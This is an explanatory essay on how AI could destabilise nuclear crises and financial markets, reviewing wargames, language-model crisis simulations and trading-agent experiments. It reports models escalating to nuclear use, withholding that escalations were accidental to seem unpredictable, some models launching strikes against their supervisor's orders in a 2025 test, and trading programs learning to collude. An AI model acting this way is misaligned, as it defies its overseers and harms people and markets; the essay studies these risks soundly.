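The most destructive possibility is that a conventional conflict makes a government fear for its nuclear weapons or its means of commanding them. The American economist Thomas Schelling analysed this kind of fear in a chapter of *The Strategy of Conflict* (1960) on "the reciprocal fear of surprise attack". In his example, a householder with a gun meets an armed burglar at night. Both would prefer the burglar to leave, but each may shoot because he thinks the other is about to.

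Suppose a government puts its loss at 100 if it is struck first, 60 if it strikes first, and 0 if neither side strikes. The loss from striking first is lower because the strike would destroy some of the enemy's weapons. If the chance that the enemy will strike is p, waiting has an expected loss of 100p, so striking first looks better once p is above 60%. If most of the enemy's weapons would survive and hit back, the loss from striking first might be 95, and p would have to be above 95%. Secure retaliatory forces therefore make it safer for both sides to wait.

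AI could make nuclear forces easier to find and destroy. Horowitz describes drones that track mobile missile launchers, and undersea sensors that help find submarines. A government that expected to lose its missiles might decide to use them first, and its enemy, knowing this, would have more reason to attack. A government that feared a very fast conventional defeat might also adopt launch on warning, which means firing before the incoming missiles land, or authorise local commanders in advance to launch. The Federation of American Scientists adds that an army might bomb a radar or command post for conventional reasons without realising that the enemy also used it for nuclear operations.

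Horowitz doubts that AI will soon make retaliatory forces easy to destroy. An attacker would have to track many launchers across a large country at once and hit them all before they moved. Finding submarines would take an enormous number of sensors, and better batteries and underwater communications. But a government that fears such a system may act before the system works. Horowitz expects that the countries least sure they could retaliate will take the greatest risks with AI, and suggests that North Korea and perhaps Pakistan may find automation more tempting than the United States does.

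During the Cold War, the Soviet Union feared that a nuclear strike could stop its leaders from ordering retaliation, so it built a partly automated system called Perimeter, or Dead Hand. If the system's sensors detected a nuclear explosion on Soviet territory and it could not reach the leadership, it would pass launch authority to an officer in a bunker. Accounts differ on whether it was ever fully deployed. A system like this could calm a crisis, because leaders who are sure of retaliation have less reason to launch at the first alarm. It could also turn a false reading and a broken communications link into a nuclear war if the officer trusted the system.

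### What wargames and surveys have found

The research institute RAND ran an early wargame on these questions and published the results in *Deterrence in the Age of Thinking Machines* (2020). The game was set in a future where China was the strongest power in its region, the United States, Japan and South Korea were trying to counterbalance it, and all of them had AI and autonomous weapons. Human players made the countries' decisions, including how much autonomy to give their forces, and some chose more autonomous settings to show resolve.

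The speed of the autonomous systems led to unintended escalation. Yuna Wong, the report's lead author, said in RAND's *The Serious Side of Gaming* (2020) that the machines had escalated in ways the players did not expect and could not manage. Her team had wondered beforehand whether robots might destroy each other without anyone caring much. In the game, people died, and the first deaths changed how the players behaved. The researchers concluded that machines would probably be worse than people at recognising signals, especially an opponent's attempts to de-escalate.

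RAND called the report exploratory, and the game is best read as showing that this kind of escalation is conceivable. The designers decided what the autonomous systems could do, and one game can't show how often real systems would behave that way. The scenario also predates the AI models and drone warfare of recent years.

Later games have addressed narrower questions. According to Breaking Defense, experts in a tabletop game run by CNAS and the Hoover Institution concluded that the United States and its allies should adopt safety rules for uncrewed vehicles even if China refused. *Human vs. Machine* (2024) describes a game about an American–Chinese crisis in which an automatic weapon misfires, but the game's main purpose was to compare human experts with language models. Evidence on how armed forces actually use AI advice is still limited, as Samotin (2026), of the US Military Academy, noted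 in April.

The most detailed recent experiments, in Schwartz and Horowitz's *Delegating Destruction* (2026), tested whether automation makes nuclear threats more effective. A threat to start a nuclear war that would destroy one's own country is hard to believe because a sane leader would probably back down, whereas a computer programmed to launch would not. The paper compares this to a driver in a game of chicken who throws the steering wheel out of the car.

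In a survey experiment, British respondents were asked to imagine that Russia had invaded Estonia in 2030 and threatened a nuclear attack if NATO used missiles or strike aircraft against its troops. In one version, President Putin kept control of the decision to launch. In the other, an AI system would launch nuclear weapons automatically if Russian sensors detected a NATO attack, and British and American intelligence had confirmed that the system was on.

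| Respondents | Belief that Russia would use nuclear weapons | Willingness to back down |
|---|---|---|
| 800 members of the public, 2023 | 12.3 percentage points higher with automation | Higher: 20% strongly opposed NATO action, against 10.9% without automation |
| About 1,060 members of the public, 2024 | Higher with automation | No statistically significant difference |
| 117 Members of Parliament, 2024 | About 39% in both versions | Support for NATO action about 9 points lower with automation |

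The first group read that a computer, not Putin, would make the final decision. The researchers removed this sentence for the later groups because it might have exaggerated the effect. Automation made the MPs more willing to back down, even though it did not make them think a nuclear attack was more likely. Schwartz and Horowitz suggest that the MPs may have been less sure of their estimates when a machine was involved, or may have thought an automated threat would be easier to cite when explaining a retreat to voters.

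*Putting Armageddon on Autopilot* (2026) describes the effects it found in its survey of MPs as "meaningful but modest". They may be smaller in a real crisis, because a government could bluff about having such a system and its enemies would find the claim hard to check. MPs answering a survey are also under far less pressure than ministers facing an invasion. Still, the results suggest that a government could gain something by removing the person who might catch a false alarm, as Stanislav Petrov caught one in 1983. The government would be taking that risk deliberately, but a sensor error could then start a war that no government had chosen.

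### Why escalation may be slower or milder

No known war has started through automated forces responding to each other. According to *Wars Are Not Accidents* (Lin-Greenberg, 2024), even unintended wars are rare, and few have begun without political leaders' authorisation. Pottinger and Turpin (2024) argue that a military accident may give a government a pretext for war but does not cause one. The strongest reason to doubt that a clash between drones would become a war between major powers is that leaders would still have to decide to send more ships, aircraft and troops. The historical record offers less reassurance about the first hour of such a clash, because it comes almost entirely from conflicts in which people approved each attack.

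The time weapons take to reach their targets also limits how much automation can speed up a conflict. Suppose leaders take 30 minutes to decide on each response. A cruise missile flying at 900 kilometres an hour takes an hour to reach a target 900 kilometres away, so instant decisions would cut the time for each response from 90 minutes to 60. A drone flying at 100 kilometres an hour covers 5 kilometres in three minutes, so the time for each response would fall from 33 minutes to 3. Ten drone responses would then take half an hour instead of five and a half hours. A government can shorten a missile exchange by responding to a launch before the missile lands, but it can also choose to wait.

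Very fast escalation is most plausible in short-range drone combat and in cyberattacks, which can cross the world in seconds. Cyber defences that strike back automatically could also hit the wrong country, because it may take days to establish who carried out an attack. Very fast escalation is least plausible in wars that require governments to move large forces over long distances. Nuclear war falls between these cases, because missiles between continents take about half an hour to arrive, which leaves time for a decision but little time to investigate an alarm.

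Governments may also react less strongly to losing a drone than to losing a crewed aircraft. Erik Lin-Greenberg found this in wargames and surveys, as The Forge recounts. But that weaker reaction may lead commanders to take more risks with drones. If drones raised the number of shootdowns from 10 to 30 a year but cut the chance that each would lead to further fighting from 4% to 2%, the expected number of escalations would rise from 0.4 to 0.6 a year.

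Past incidents support both sides of this argument. In February 2018 Israel shot down an armed Iranian drone that had entered its airspace from Syria, then bombed the base it came from. Syrian missiles brought down an Israeli F-16 during the raid, and Israel launched wider strikes around Damascus until Russia intervened. The drone started the exchange, but the largest response followed the loss of a crewed aircraft. In June 2019 Iran shot down an American Global Hawk surveillance drone. President Trump ordered a strike on Iran but called it off less than an hour before it was due, partly because he thought it disproportionate, and the United States carried out cyberattacks instead. If the retaliation had been automatic, he would have had no time to reconsider.

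Better information could also calm a crisis. If an incoming missile will land in 25 minutes and analysts need 10 to confirm the launch, leaders have 15 minutes to decide. Software that confirmed it in 4 minutes would give them 21. The extra six minutes would help only if leaders used them to check the warning, and an enemy with faster missiles could remove that extra time. Horowitz thinks the danger is greatest when a technology is new and people trust it too much, and that it should fall as they learn its limits. They may then trust it too little and ignore a system that could have exposed a false alarm. He accepts that there isn't enough evidence yet to tell whether AI will make nuclear crises safer or more dangerous overall.

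## What language models do in simulated military crises

A government can leave every decision to use force to people and still depend on AI, because military staff have begun using large language models to draft the options commanders choose from. *Red Lines and Grey Zones in the Fog of War* (Drinkall, 2025) lists the American programmes. Scale AI adapted Meta's Llama 3 into Defense Llama, which generates courses of action and analyses adversaries. In 2025, Scale AI, Anduril and Microsoft began building Thunderforge for the American commands in Europe and the Indo-Pacific. The system drafts operations plans and tests them in simulated battles. That summer, the Pentagon also gave OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and xAI contracts for AI agents.

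*The Nuclear Decision-Making Benchmark* (Jensen, Reynolds and colleagues, 2026) notes that seven of the nine nuclear-armed states, all except Israel and North Korea, have said in some form that people will control decisions to use nuclear weapons. Those promises do not cover the analysis given to the people who decide. *Escalation Risks from Language Models in Military and Diplomatic Decision-Making* (Rivera, Mukobi and colleagues, 2024) warns that officials who rely too heavily on a model's advice could in effect let it make the decisions.

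### The first experiments

Rivera and colleagues had a single model play eight invented nations. Over 14 simulated days, each nation chose from 27 actions that ranged from trade talks to nuclear attack, and a second model described the consequences. The researchers tested five models in three starting situations. All five escalated, even when the game began without a conflict, and the researchers found no pattern that predicted when. The models tended to start arms races, and in rare cases they used nuclear weapons. GPT-4-Base was the most aggressive, but it had not gone through the usual training to avoid harmful answers, so it is a poor guide to the models that companies normally sell.

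*Human vs. Machine* compared three OpenAI models with 214 national security experts, who played the same simulated crisis between the United States and China in 48 teams. GPT-3.5 chose 16 of the 21 possible actions about as often as the experts did, compared with 10 for GPT-4 and 9 for GPT-4o. All three models were more likely than the experts to recommend holding fire unless fired upon, but GPT-4 and GPT-4o were also more likely to use a new AI weapon for automated targeting.

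The models' choices barely changed when the researchers described the imaginary players as pacifists or as aggressive sociopaths, and the players almost never disagreed in the discussions the models wrote for them. A commander who asked one of these models to imagine a hostile leader or a sceptical colleague might therefore have received much the same opinion each time.

### Payne's nuclear games

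The most detailed experiment is Payne's *AI Arms and Influence* (February 2026), in which OpenAI's GPT-5.2, Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4 and Google's Gemini 3 Flash played the leaders of two invented nuclear powers. Each model played six games against each rival and one against itself, for a total of 21 games and 329 turns.

On every turn, each model assessed the situation and predicted the other side's next move. It then announced an intended move and privately chose its actual one. The two models' actual moves took effect at the same time, so each had to choose without seeing the other's.

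The models chose from 30 moves, ranging from complete surrender to a nuclear attack on the enemy's capital and population. Payne gave each move a value between −95 and 1,000, which the models could not see. The side that made the higher-valued move generally gained territory in proportion to the difference in value, and a large enough lead won the game at once.

The models used tactical nuclear weapons, which are meant for military targets, in 20 of the 21 games. This count may be slightly too high because Payne included every move valued at 450 or more, the level of a limited nuclear strike, and two of those moves only threatened cities. No model chose any of the eight concessions, even the one that required only symbolic gestures of restraint. The mildest move they made was to return all forces to their pre-crisis positions, which they did 45 times, or in 6.9% of their choices. Opponents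 de-escalated after only 25% of nuclear threats and strikes.

The rules explain part of this. A concession usually gave territory to the other side, and the scoring did not reward a settlement. Mutual destruction occurred only if both sides chose full nuclear war on the same turn, so one side could win by launching alone.

Claude won all six of its open-ended games against the other models. At low levels of conflict, its actions matched its announcements 84% of the time, which gave its rivals reason to rely on those announcements. At higher levels, 60–70% of its moves went further than it had announced, and its rivals did not adjust, although they had access to its record.

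GPT-5.2 was cautious in open-ended games and lost all four against other models. In games with a deadline, it won six of eight. Its highest move in a typical game was 175 without a deadline, which meant moving tactical nuclear weapons forward, and 900 with one, which falls between threatening the enemy's cities and preparing to strike them. Payne suggests that training had made the model restrained, but that this restraint gave way when it was otherwise certain to lose. He could not check this without access to OpenAI's training methods.

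The two sets of games also differed in their stakes. The open-ended ones concerned alliances and shifts in power, while two of the four deadline scenarios threatened the player's survival. In one of those, Payne told the models that success required "decisive nuclear action". This makes it hard to attribute the results to the deadline alone. But the deadline probably had some effect, because GPT-5.2 also used nuclear weapons in both of its games about mining rights, where Payne's description of the crisis did not mention them.

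### How an accident looked to the other side

Payne also simulated the kind of accident that could start an unintended war. Whenever a model made a nuclear-level move, the game had a 5–15% chance of replacing it with a move one to three steps higher. The chance was greatest when the model had rated the risk of miscalculation as high. Only the model whose move was replaced was told that the change was an accident.

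Accidents caused both of GPT-5.2's full nuclear wars. In one game, it chose a final warning, and an accident raised this by one step to full nuclear war. In the other, on turn 19 of 20, it chose several tactical strikes that it described as "strictly limited to military targets", and an accident raised these by three steps to full nuclear war. Only Gemini chose full nuclear war, on the fourth turn of a game in which each side had reason to fear a first strike.

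Accidents occurred in 18 of the 21 games. The models could have explained them in their public statements, and Payne prompted them to consider doing so, but none told its opponent that an escalation was unintended. Some reasoned that looking unpredictable might help them. Opponents read the accidents as deliberate. For instance, after one of Claude's accidents, GPT-5.2 concluded that Claude had a "consistent escalation bias".

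This was wrong about the accident but a fair description of Claude. Suppose a state deliberately goes beyond its announcements on 60 turns in 100 and intends to do what it announced on the other 40. If accidents happen on 10% of turns, they will cause 4 more surprises among those 40. Its opponent sees 64 surprises, of which only 4, about 6%, are purely accidental. If the state had always intended to do what it announced, every surprise would have been an accident. A government that has been honest about its intentions therefore has a better chance of convincing an enemy that an attack was an accident.

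### The same question five times

Payne's 21 games are too few to measure a model's tendencies precisely. Jensen and colleagues, from the Center for Strategic and International Studies (CSIS) and Scale AI, asked much simpler questions on a far larger scale. Experts in international relations wrote 151 scenarios, about half on nuclear escalation and the rest on arms control and the spread of nuclear weapons. The researchers turned these into 9,514 prompts by changing which country the model advised and adding sentences to some scenarios. They ran each prompt five times on each of eight models, producing 380,560 responses.

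In the escalation scenarios, a model could recommend no escalation, a conventional threat, a conventional attack, a nuclear threat or a nuclear attack. Depending on the model, 8% to 23% of answers were nuclear options, nearly all of them threats. Each model recommended a nuclear attack in fewer than 2% of its answers, and Claude Sonnet 4.5 never did. A model that answered at random would have chosen a nuclear option 40% of the time. The researchers did not give the scenarios to human experts, so it is unknown how often experts would choose a nuclear option.

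The models were also inconsistent. A model's five answers to the same escalation prompt all agreed only 43% of the time, with rates ranging from 25% for DeepSeek to 72% for Gemini. On 24% of prompts, the same model recommended a nuclear option in some runs and a non-nuclear one in others. Gemini was the most consistent model and also the one that most often chose a nuclear attack.

Testers who ask a question only once can easily miss a dangerous answer. If one in five of a model's answers recommends a nuclear threat, a single test has an 80% chance of missing it. Five tests have a 33% chance of all missing it (0.8⁵), and it takes 14 tests to bring that chance below 5%.

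The country a model advised affected its choices more than added pressure did. Models chose a nuclear option in 31% of answers when they advised North Korea and 10% when they advised the United States. Some of this gap may reflect real policy. States differ in how readily they threaten to use nuclear weapons, and the models sometimes cited such policies, including China's promise not to use them first. Sentences that described a threat to the state's survival and a possible strategic nuclear strike increased the rate of nuclear choices by 8.3 percentage points for DeepSeek and about 4 each for GPT-5.2 and GLM. The effect was not statistically significant for the other five models.

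### Asking in Japanese

The language of the prompt can affect whether a model launches nuclear weapons. *Don't Want Your LLM to Recommend Nuclear Strike?* (Touchent, 2026) tested nine models in a game where they had the last move and only their side had nuclear weapons. A launch guaranteed victory, and the enemy could not retaliate. In one version, the model's side was already certain to win, so a launch gained it nothing. Claude Sonnet 4.6 still launched in 40% of runs in English, but never in Japanese. Gemini Pro 3.1 launched in 53% of runs in English and 13% in Japanese.

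To find out why, Touchent told Claude Sonnet which language to reason in:

| Language of the prompt | Told to reason in English | Told to reason in Japanese |
|---|---|---|
| English | 93% launched | 37% launched |
| Japanese | 80% launched | 7% launched |

The language of the reasoning mattered more than the language of the prompt. Claude used moral terms more often when it reasoned in Japanese, although the prompt contained none. Touchent suggests that Japanese writing links nuclear weapons more closely to their victims, and that the models learned this association in training. This is a guess, because the training data is secret and no model mentioned Hiroshima or Nagasaki.

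Claude launched in 40% of runs when it had no instruction about language, and in 93% when it was told to write out its analysis in English, although that instruction had nothing to do with war. Five other models, including GPT-5.2, launched in most runs whatever the language.

### Why the results differ so much

GPT-5.2 took part in three of these studies, which makes it possible to compare the tests while keeping the model the same:

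| Test | What GPT-5.2 had to decide | How often it reached nuclear use |
|---|---|---|
| Payne, no deadline | Every move in a long game | 17% of games |
| Payne, with a deadline | Every move in a shorter game | 100% of games |
| Touchent, in English | One last move, with no possible retaliation | 100% of runs |
| Jensen and colleagues | One recommendation from five options | Under 2% of answers |

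Some of the difference comes from counting games in one study and single answers in another. Payne's average game had about 16 turns, or about 31 choices across both sides. If each choice had an independent 2% chance of being a nuclear attack, 47% of games would include at least one. To reach 95%, the chance per choice would have to be about 9%. Repetition can therefore make rare choices look common, but it does not fully account for Payne's result. His players also reacted to each other, so one nuclear strike made another more likely.

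Incentives probably account for much of the rest. In *Where Does AI Escalation Come From?*, League and Dawson (2026) let AI players set their own aims and propose any move in a border dispute between two nuclear powers. The players avoided war, and did so again after the researchers gave one side more tactical nuclear weapons. They turned to nuclear weapons only when League and Dawson told that side to settle the dispute on its own terms. Ankit Panda and Andrew Reddie suggest instead that models escalate because they learn from a large literature on nuclear threats and a much smaller one on ending crises. League and Dawson ran each version only a few times and accept that their games cannot settle the matter. Even if incentives are the cause, this is only somewhat reassuring, because a military staff would normally give its model an objective too.

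A fixed list of options also affects models' answers. When Jensen and colleagues added "None of the above" to a sample of questions, models chose it in 19% of escalation answers and in 14 of 24 answers on arms control. In all 14, the models proposed to cooperate under certain conditions, but the original options were only to cooperate or refuse. The list of moves in Payne's games did not include offering a trade.

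Behaviour also varies between models, even closely related ones. *I gave five AIs the nuclear button* (Fitoussi, 2026) informally tested whether newer models would destroy a missile battery that was about to kill 1,000 civilians, when the strike would kill 1,000 civilians on the other side. Claude Sonnet 5.5 never struck in 32 runs when the civilians the strike would kill were American, but struck in 27 of 32 when they were Chinese or Iranian. This pattern was weaker in Claude Haiku 5.5 and absent in Claude Opus 5.5. In Drinkall's simulations of conflict, Llama 3.1 chose an average of 3.47 strikes on civilian targets and Gemini 2.5 chose 0.90.

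If two governments relied on the same model, its errors could reinforce each other, as shared errors can among traders. Payne's few games between copies of the same model suggest that this depends on the model. Claude against Claude crossed the nuclear threshold by turn 4 and ended on turn 7, while GPT-5.2 against itself lasted all 40 turns and never went beyond announcing that nuclear weapons were under consideration.

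### Simple ways to reduce escalation

If small changes in wording can make a model more aggressive, others might calm it. Elbaum and Panter (2025), in *Managing Escalation in Off-the-Shelf Large Language Models*, repeated the simulation by Rivera and colleagues with a small model, Mistral-7B, and tried changes that any user could make:

| Change | Fall in average escalation score |
|---|---|
| Add a 50-word summary of research on escalation | 8% |
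| Ask the model to plan how to balance its aims against the risks | 28% |
| Reduce the temperature from 1 to 0.5 | 38% |
| Reduce the temperature from 1 to 0.01 | 48% |
| Ask the model to think about ways to de-escalate | 57% |

Temperature controls how much randomness goes into a model's choice of words. The model gives each candidate word a score z, and the word's probability is proportional to e^(z/T), where T is the temperature. Halving T squares the ratio between two probabilities. As a simplified example, suppose a model must choose between a peaceful reply and a violent one, and the peaceful reply is four times as likely at a temperature of 1. At 0.5 it becomes 16 times as likely, and the chance of the violent reply falls from 20% to about 6%. If the violent reply were instead four times as likely at a temperature of 1, the same change would raise its chance from 80% to about 94%.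 A low temperature makes a model more predictable, but this helps only if the model's usual answer is good.

Elbaum and Panter conclude that it is too early to call for restrictions on these models in national security. Their results show that some escalation came from careless use. But they ran each version only ten times on one model, and even with the best prompt, the nations' escalation was higher at the end of the game than their average during it. They also did not measure whether the nations achieved their aims. Opponents can exploit restraint, as GPT-5.2's losses in Payne's open-ended games showed, so an adviser that always recommends backing down would not be much use either.

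### How far this applies to real advice

None of these experiments tested for automation bias, because none measured whether a model's advice changed an officer's decision. Payne says nobody proposes to let language models make nuclear decisions. The systems that armed forces use have their own instructions, documents and tools, and may behave quite differently from the public models in these tests.

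Developers have since replaced most of the models tested with newer ones, as Payne expected when he published, but the problem may remain. *AI Researchers Must Help Lead Arms Control to Mitigate Military AI Risks* (2026) summarises a 2025 test of 12 models newer than those Rivera and colleagues tested. Some launched nuclear strikes against their supervisor's orders, and better reasoning did not prevent it. Percentages from the older models may be out of date and are not a sound basis for judging a system now in service.

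The evidence that language models generally tend to choose nuclear war is weak, because the highest rates came from games that rewarded escalation. There is much stronger evidence, from hundreds of thousands of answers and several research groups, that their advice can change for poor reasons. This matters even when a person makes the decision, because an officer who asks once sees one confident recommendation, with no sign that the same model might have advised the opposite a minute later. Scale AI's *Introducing NDM Bench* (2026) recommends repeating each question, shuffling the options and varying the country and the wording before a model informs real decisions. Military staff could also do some of this during a crisis and show the commander how much the answers differed.

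## How AI agents could destabilise financial markets

A military officer can ask a language model the same question several times before acting on its advice, but a trading program usually acts on its first answer. Its trade then changes the price that other programs react to. In a falling market, this can lead to a selling spiral, in which sales push a price down and the lower price causes more sales.

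### How a selling spiral works

A spiral can start when bad news lowers the price of an asset that many investors own, such as a group of shares. Some investors have risk limits that make them sell once their losses pass a set size. Others sell at about the same time because they follow the same signals, such as a price dropping below its recent average. Market makers, the firms that normally buy from sellers and resell later, offer less or stop buying because they could lose money if the price keeps falling. Each sale then moves the price further. Lenders that hold the shares as security for loans demand more security because the shares are worth less. Borrowers without spare cash have to sell shares to pay, and the price falls again.

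Suppose ten funds each own £100 million of the same shares, bought with £80 million of loans and £20 million of their own money. Their lenders require each fund's own money to equal at least 20% of its holdings. If the price falls 5%, each fund's shares are worth £95 million, but it still owes £80 million, so it has only £15 million of its own money left. That supports holdings of at most £75 million, so each fund must sell £20 million of shares, a total of £200 million across the ten funds.

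In a calm market, assume that every £100 million of sales lowers the price by 1%. In a thin market, where many buyers have withdrawn, assume that it lowers the price by 3%. The same 5% fall then leads to very different results:

| | Calm market | Thin market |
|---|---|---|
| Forced sales, round 1 | £200m | £200m |
| Round 2 | £60m | £180m |
| Round 3 | £16m | £113m |
| Round 4 | £4m | £52m |
| All rounds | £282m | £576m |
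| Total fall in price | about 8% | about 20% |

The amount a fund must sell depends on its leverage, L, which is its holdings divided by its own money. Suppose it starts with holdings of A, and the price falls by a fraction x. Its own money drops from A/L to A/L − xA, so its lenders now allow it holdings of L times that, or A − LxA. It actually has A − xA. The difference, which it must sell, is:

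(L − 1)·x·A

A 5% fall forces a fund with a leverage of 5 to sell shares worth 20% of its original holdings, and a fund with a leverage of 10 to sell shares worth 45%.

Each fund could easily overlook this danger, because its own £20 million of sales would lower the price by only 0.6% even in the thin market. A manager who tested the fund's plans in isolation would conclude that it could sell safely. Lenders can also make things worse by tightening their terms. If they became nervous after the first round and required 25% instead of 20%, the funds would have to sell another £150 million even if the price had stopped falling.

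Selling spirals can happen without AI or even very fast trading. In autumn 2022, British pension funds sold government bonds to meet demands for collateral, and the Bank of England had to buy bonds to stop prices falling. In a milder case in 2026, hedge funds cut their borrowing and sold French government bonds. The Bank of England's *Financial Stability Report* (2026) cites market intelligence that these sales contributed to a rise in French bond yields, which rise when prices fall. This had little effect on other markets, including the British government bond market.

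### Two failures of conventional software

Two earlier failures show what automated trading can do without modern AI. Staff at two American regulators, the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) and the Commodity Futures Trading Commission, published their findings on the Flash Crash in September 2010.

By the afternoon of 6 May 2010, worries about European government debt had lowered share prices and driven away buyers. At 2:32 pm a mutual fund company started a program to sell 75,000 futures contracts on the S&P 500 share index, worth about $4.1 billion. The program was set to sell at 9% of the previous minute's trading volume, whatever the price. High-speed trading firms bought many of the contracts, then began selling them, largely to each other. This raised trading volume, so the program sold faster even though there were few new buyers. In one 14-second period the high-speed firms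 traded more than 27,000 contracts but increased their combined holdings by only about 200.

Offers to buy the futures fell to about $58 million, less than 1% of their level that morning. The main share indices, already down more than 4% on the day, dropped another 5–6% within minutes. After an automatic five-second pause at 2:45 pm, the futures began to recover. Individual shares took longer to recover because many firms had switched off their trading systems when prices moved strangely. More than 20,000 trades, in over 300 shares and funds, took place at prices more than 60% above or below those of moments earlier. Some shares sold for a penny and others for $100,000. Most prices were back to normal by about 3 pm, and the exchanges later cancelled the most extreme trades.

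The futures exchange disputed the emphasis on one seller, whose contracts made up a small share of the day's trading. American prosecutors later charged a London trader, Navinder Sarao, with placing large orders that he intended to cancel, and he pleaded guilty in 2016. How much he contributed to the crash is still uncertain. The official account doesn't depend on a malfunction. The selling program followed its owner's instructions, and it was dangerous because it used trading volume as a measure of how many willing buyers there were.

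An incomplete software update led to Knight Capital's loss on 1 August 2012, according to an SEC order of October 2013. Knight's staff had installed new trading code on only seven of eight servers. On the eighth, customers' orders activated an old program that the firm had stopped using in 2003. That program could no longer detect when an order was complete, so it kept trading. In 45 minutes, it turned 212 customer orders into more than 4 million trades in 154 stocks.

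Knight's computers had sent staff 97 emails about the error before the market opened, but nobody acted on them. While trying to fix the problem, staff removed the new code from the seven working servers, which activated the old program there too. Knight lost more than $460 million, about $10 million a minute, and within days needed outside investors to rescue it.

Knight's trading system was poorly guarded, and Knight itself bore most of the damage. The program moved the prices of dozens of stocks but did not start a market-wide spiral, probably in part because it bought some stocks and sold others in similar amounts. A faulty program that only sold, or the same fault at many firms, could have harmed others much more.

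### What AI agents could add

Knight's engineers could read their code afterwards and find the mistake, but an AI agent may learn its strategy from data, and its owner may not know that strategy until it fails. *Monsters in the deep?* (Hall, 2024), a speech by Jonathan Hall, an external member of the Bank of England's Financial Policy Committee, examines what such agents might do.

Hall imagined a program called Val that learns from past prices and economic data, then buys cheap assets and sells expensive ones. In calm years Val would do better than people, so investors would move their money to it and human traders would leave the business. Prices would become more accurate. But as more money follows a strategy, each trade earns less, and funds have to borrow more to maintain their returns. When buyers were needed, the market would therefore have higher leverage and fewer people with a different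 view.

Something similar happened without AI in the 1990s. The hedge fund LTCM, whose partners included Nobel prize winners, made large profits with mathematical trading strategies, and banks hired mathematicians to do the same. After the Russian financial crisis of 1998, LTCM almost collapsed, and the Federal Reserve had to coordinate a rescue. Hall, who was a young trader at the time, thinks this could happen again in a market full of brilliant programs.

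He also worries about sudden changes of judgement. Researchers made an image-recognition program mistake a panda for a gibbon by altering the picture so slightly that people couldn't see the difference. A tiny change in market prices might likewise turn an agent's "buy" into a "strong sell", and observers couldn't easily tell whether the agent had made an error or found real information. The economist Markus Brunnermeier makes a similar point in *Artificial Intelligence and the Brave New World in Finance* (2026), arguing that agents can learn how people think while people may be unable to predict the agents, and that this can make prices harder to interpret. In a selling spiral, potential buyers would have to guess whether the sellers knew something, and many would probably wait.

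Traders can also profit by deliberately making a fall worse. Suppose a share worth £10 has dropped to £9 because indebted funds are selling it. A trader who cares about its value will buy, but one who expects the funds to keep selling can sell at £9, buy back at £8 and make £1 a share. The initial sale helps push the price down. People already trade this way. An agent scored only on profit could discover the method and apply it to thousands of assets, even if nobody at the firm had decided to profit from other funds' distress. Hall warned that agents which study other traders' buying and selling could learn to amplify shocks.

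Agents could also act in several parts of the financial system at once. For example, savers' agents might read a false report about a bank and move deposits out of it in the same minute, while trading agents sell the bank's shares. The falling share price would then seem to confirm the report. According to Business Quarter, the Bank of England has warned that autonomous AI could add to pressure on liquidity, the supply of ready cash and willing buyers, as its use spreads through payments, trading and investment services.

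### Investors that learned to run

Anand, Kazinnik and colleagues (2026) simulated one version of this danger by having independent AI agents play investors deciding whether to leave their money in a mutual fund or redeem their shares, meaning sell them back to the fund for cash. The European Central Bank published a summary of the experiments in May 2026, in *Financial stability in the age of artificial intelligence*, although the views in it are those of the researchers.

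Whether an investor should stay or leave depends on the state of the economy. If it is bad enough, the fund fails whatever investors do. If it is good enough, the fund survives even if everyone leaves, so nobody has a reason to leave. Between those levels, the fund survives if investors stay and fails if they all leave, so it makes sense for each investor to do what the others do.

The researchers compared two kinds of AI investor, Q-learning programs and large language models. Q-learning programs learn by trial and error which action brings the highest reward. All of them redeemed, even when the economy was strong enough for the fund to survive every investor withdrawing. The language models never redeemed in a strong economy. When economic conditions were in the middle range, identical language models with identical instructions made different forecasts of what the others would do, so their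 behaviour was hard to predict.

Anand and colleagues attribute the Q-learning result to the "hot stove effect", named after a remark by Mark Twain about a cat that sits on a hot stove and afterwards avoids cold ones too. A Q-learning program keeps an estimate of what each action pays. After each result, a simple version updates the estimate like this:

new estimate = old estimate + α × (payoff − old estimate)

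The number α sets how much weight the program gives the latest result. Suppose α is 0.3, and staying in the fund pays 1.5 nine times out of ten and nothing the tenth time, for an average of 1.35. Redeeming always pays 1. If the program's estimate for staying is 1.35 when the fund defaults, the estimate drops to 0.945. This is less than 1, so the program redeems and stops collecting the results that would correct its estimate. If many programs redeem together, the fund must sell its assets cheaply, and any program that tries staying again may well lose money and lower its estimate further.

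These figures are invented, but they show how a sensible learning rule can produce a run for no good reason. The simulation is less convincing as a forecast, because trading firms can train their programs on long records of past markets, and an investor who has left a real fund can still check whether it survived. A program that learned from such information would be less likely to get stuck.

The researchers also gave each investor its own slightly inaccurate information about the economy. This made the language models' beliefs more alike and led them to act the same way, while the Q-learning investors did not respond to the information. More agreement makes a market easier to predict, but it helps the fund only when the models agree to stay.

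### Programs that learned to collude

Trading programs can also learn to coordinate in ways that benefit their owners at other people's expense. Suppose two market makers each earn 10p a share and split 1,000 shares a round, so each makes £50. If one accepts 9p, it gets all the business and makes £90 in that round. But if its rival then cuts its margin to 1p and the first has to match it, each makes only £5 in the next round. The market maker that undercut its rival has made £95 over the two rounds, £5 less than if both had stayed at 10p. Two programs can discover this by trial and error and keep their margins high without communicating.

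The best-known experiment appears in *Artificial Intelligence, Algorithmic Pricing, and Collusion* (2020), by the economists Emilio Calvano, Giacomo Calzolari, Vincenzo Denicolò and Sergio Pastorello. Two Q-learning programs repeatedly chose from 15 prices for competing products, using only the prices from the previous round as memory. The economists measured collusion on a scale from 0%, the profit under normal competition, to 100%, the profit if the two acted as a monopoly. The programs typically reached 70–90%. When the economists forced one program to cut its price for a round, the other responded by cutting its own, and both then gradually returned to the higher level. The average was 64% with three programs and 56% with four.

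Those programs sold ordinary products and needed hundreds of thousands of rounds to learn. Jean-Edouard Colliard, Thierry Foucault and Stefano Lovo studied the same question in financial markets, using Q-learning market makers whose customers sometimes knew more about an asset's value than the market makers did. The programs learned to allow for this, but they still charged more than the competitive price. The excess shrank as the number of market makers grew.

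Winston Dou, Itay Goldstein and Yan Ji used trading programs to simulate investors with private information about an asset's value. Such investors can earn more as a group if each trades lightly, because heavy trading reveals what they know. The programs learned to do this in two ways. In some markets, they punished heavy trading by trading heavily themselves for a while. In others, they traded too cautiously after heavy trading had gone badly, much like the Q-learning investors who left the fund. Either way, prices contained less information and the market was less liquid.

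Anand and colleagues point out that the colluding programs all gain, whereas the programs in the fund experiment that rush to withdraw from the fund all lose. Collusion still matters for stability because a market where trading is expensive is less able to absorb sudden sales. Goldstein told a gathering of central bankers in Portugal that algorithms can also learn to manipulate prices together, "creating bubbles leading to crashes", according to The Star's *Analysis-AI hopes and fears dominate global central bank meet* (2026).

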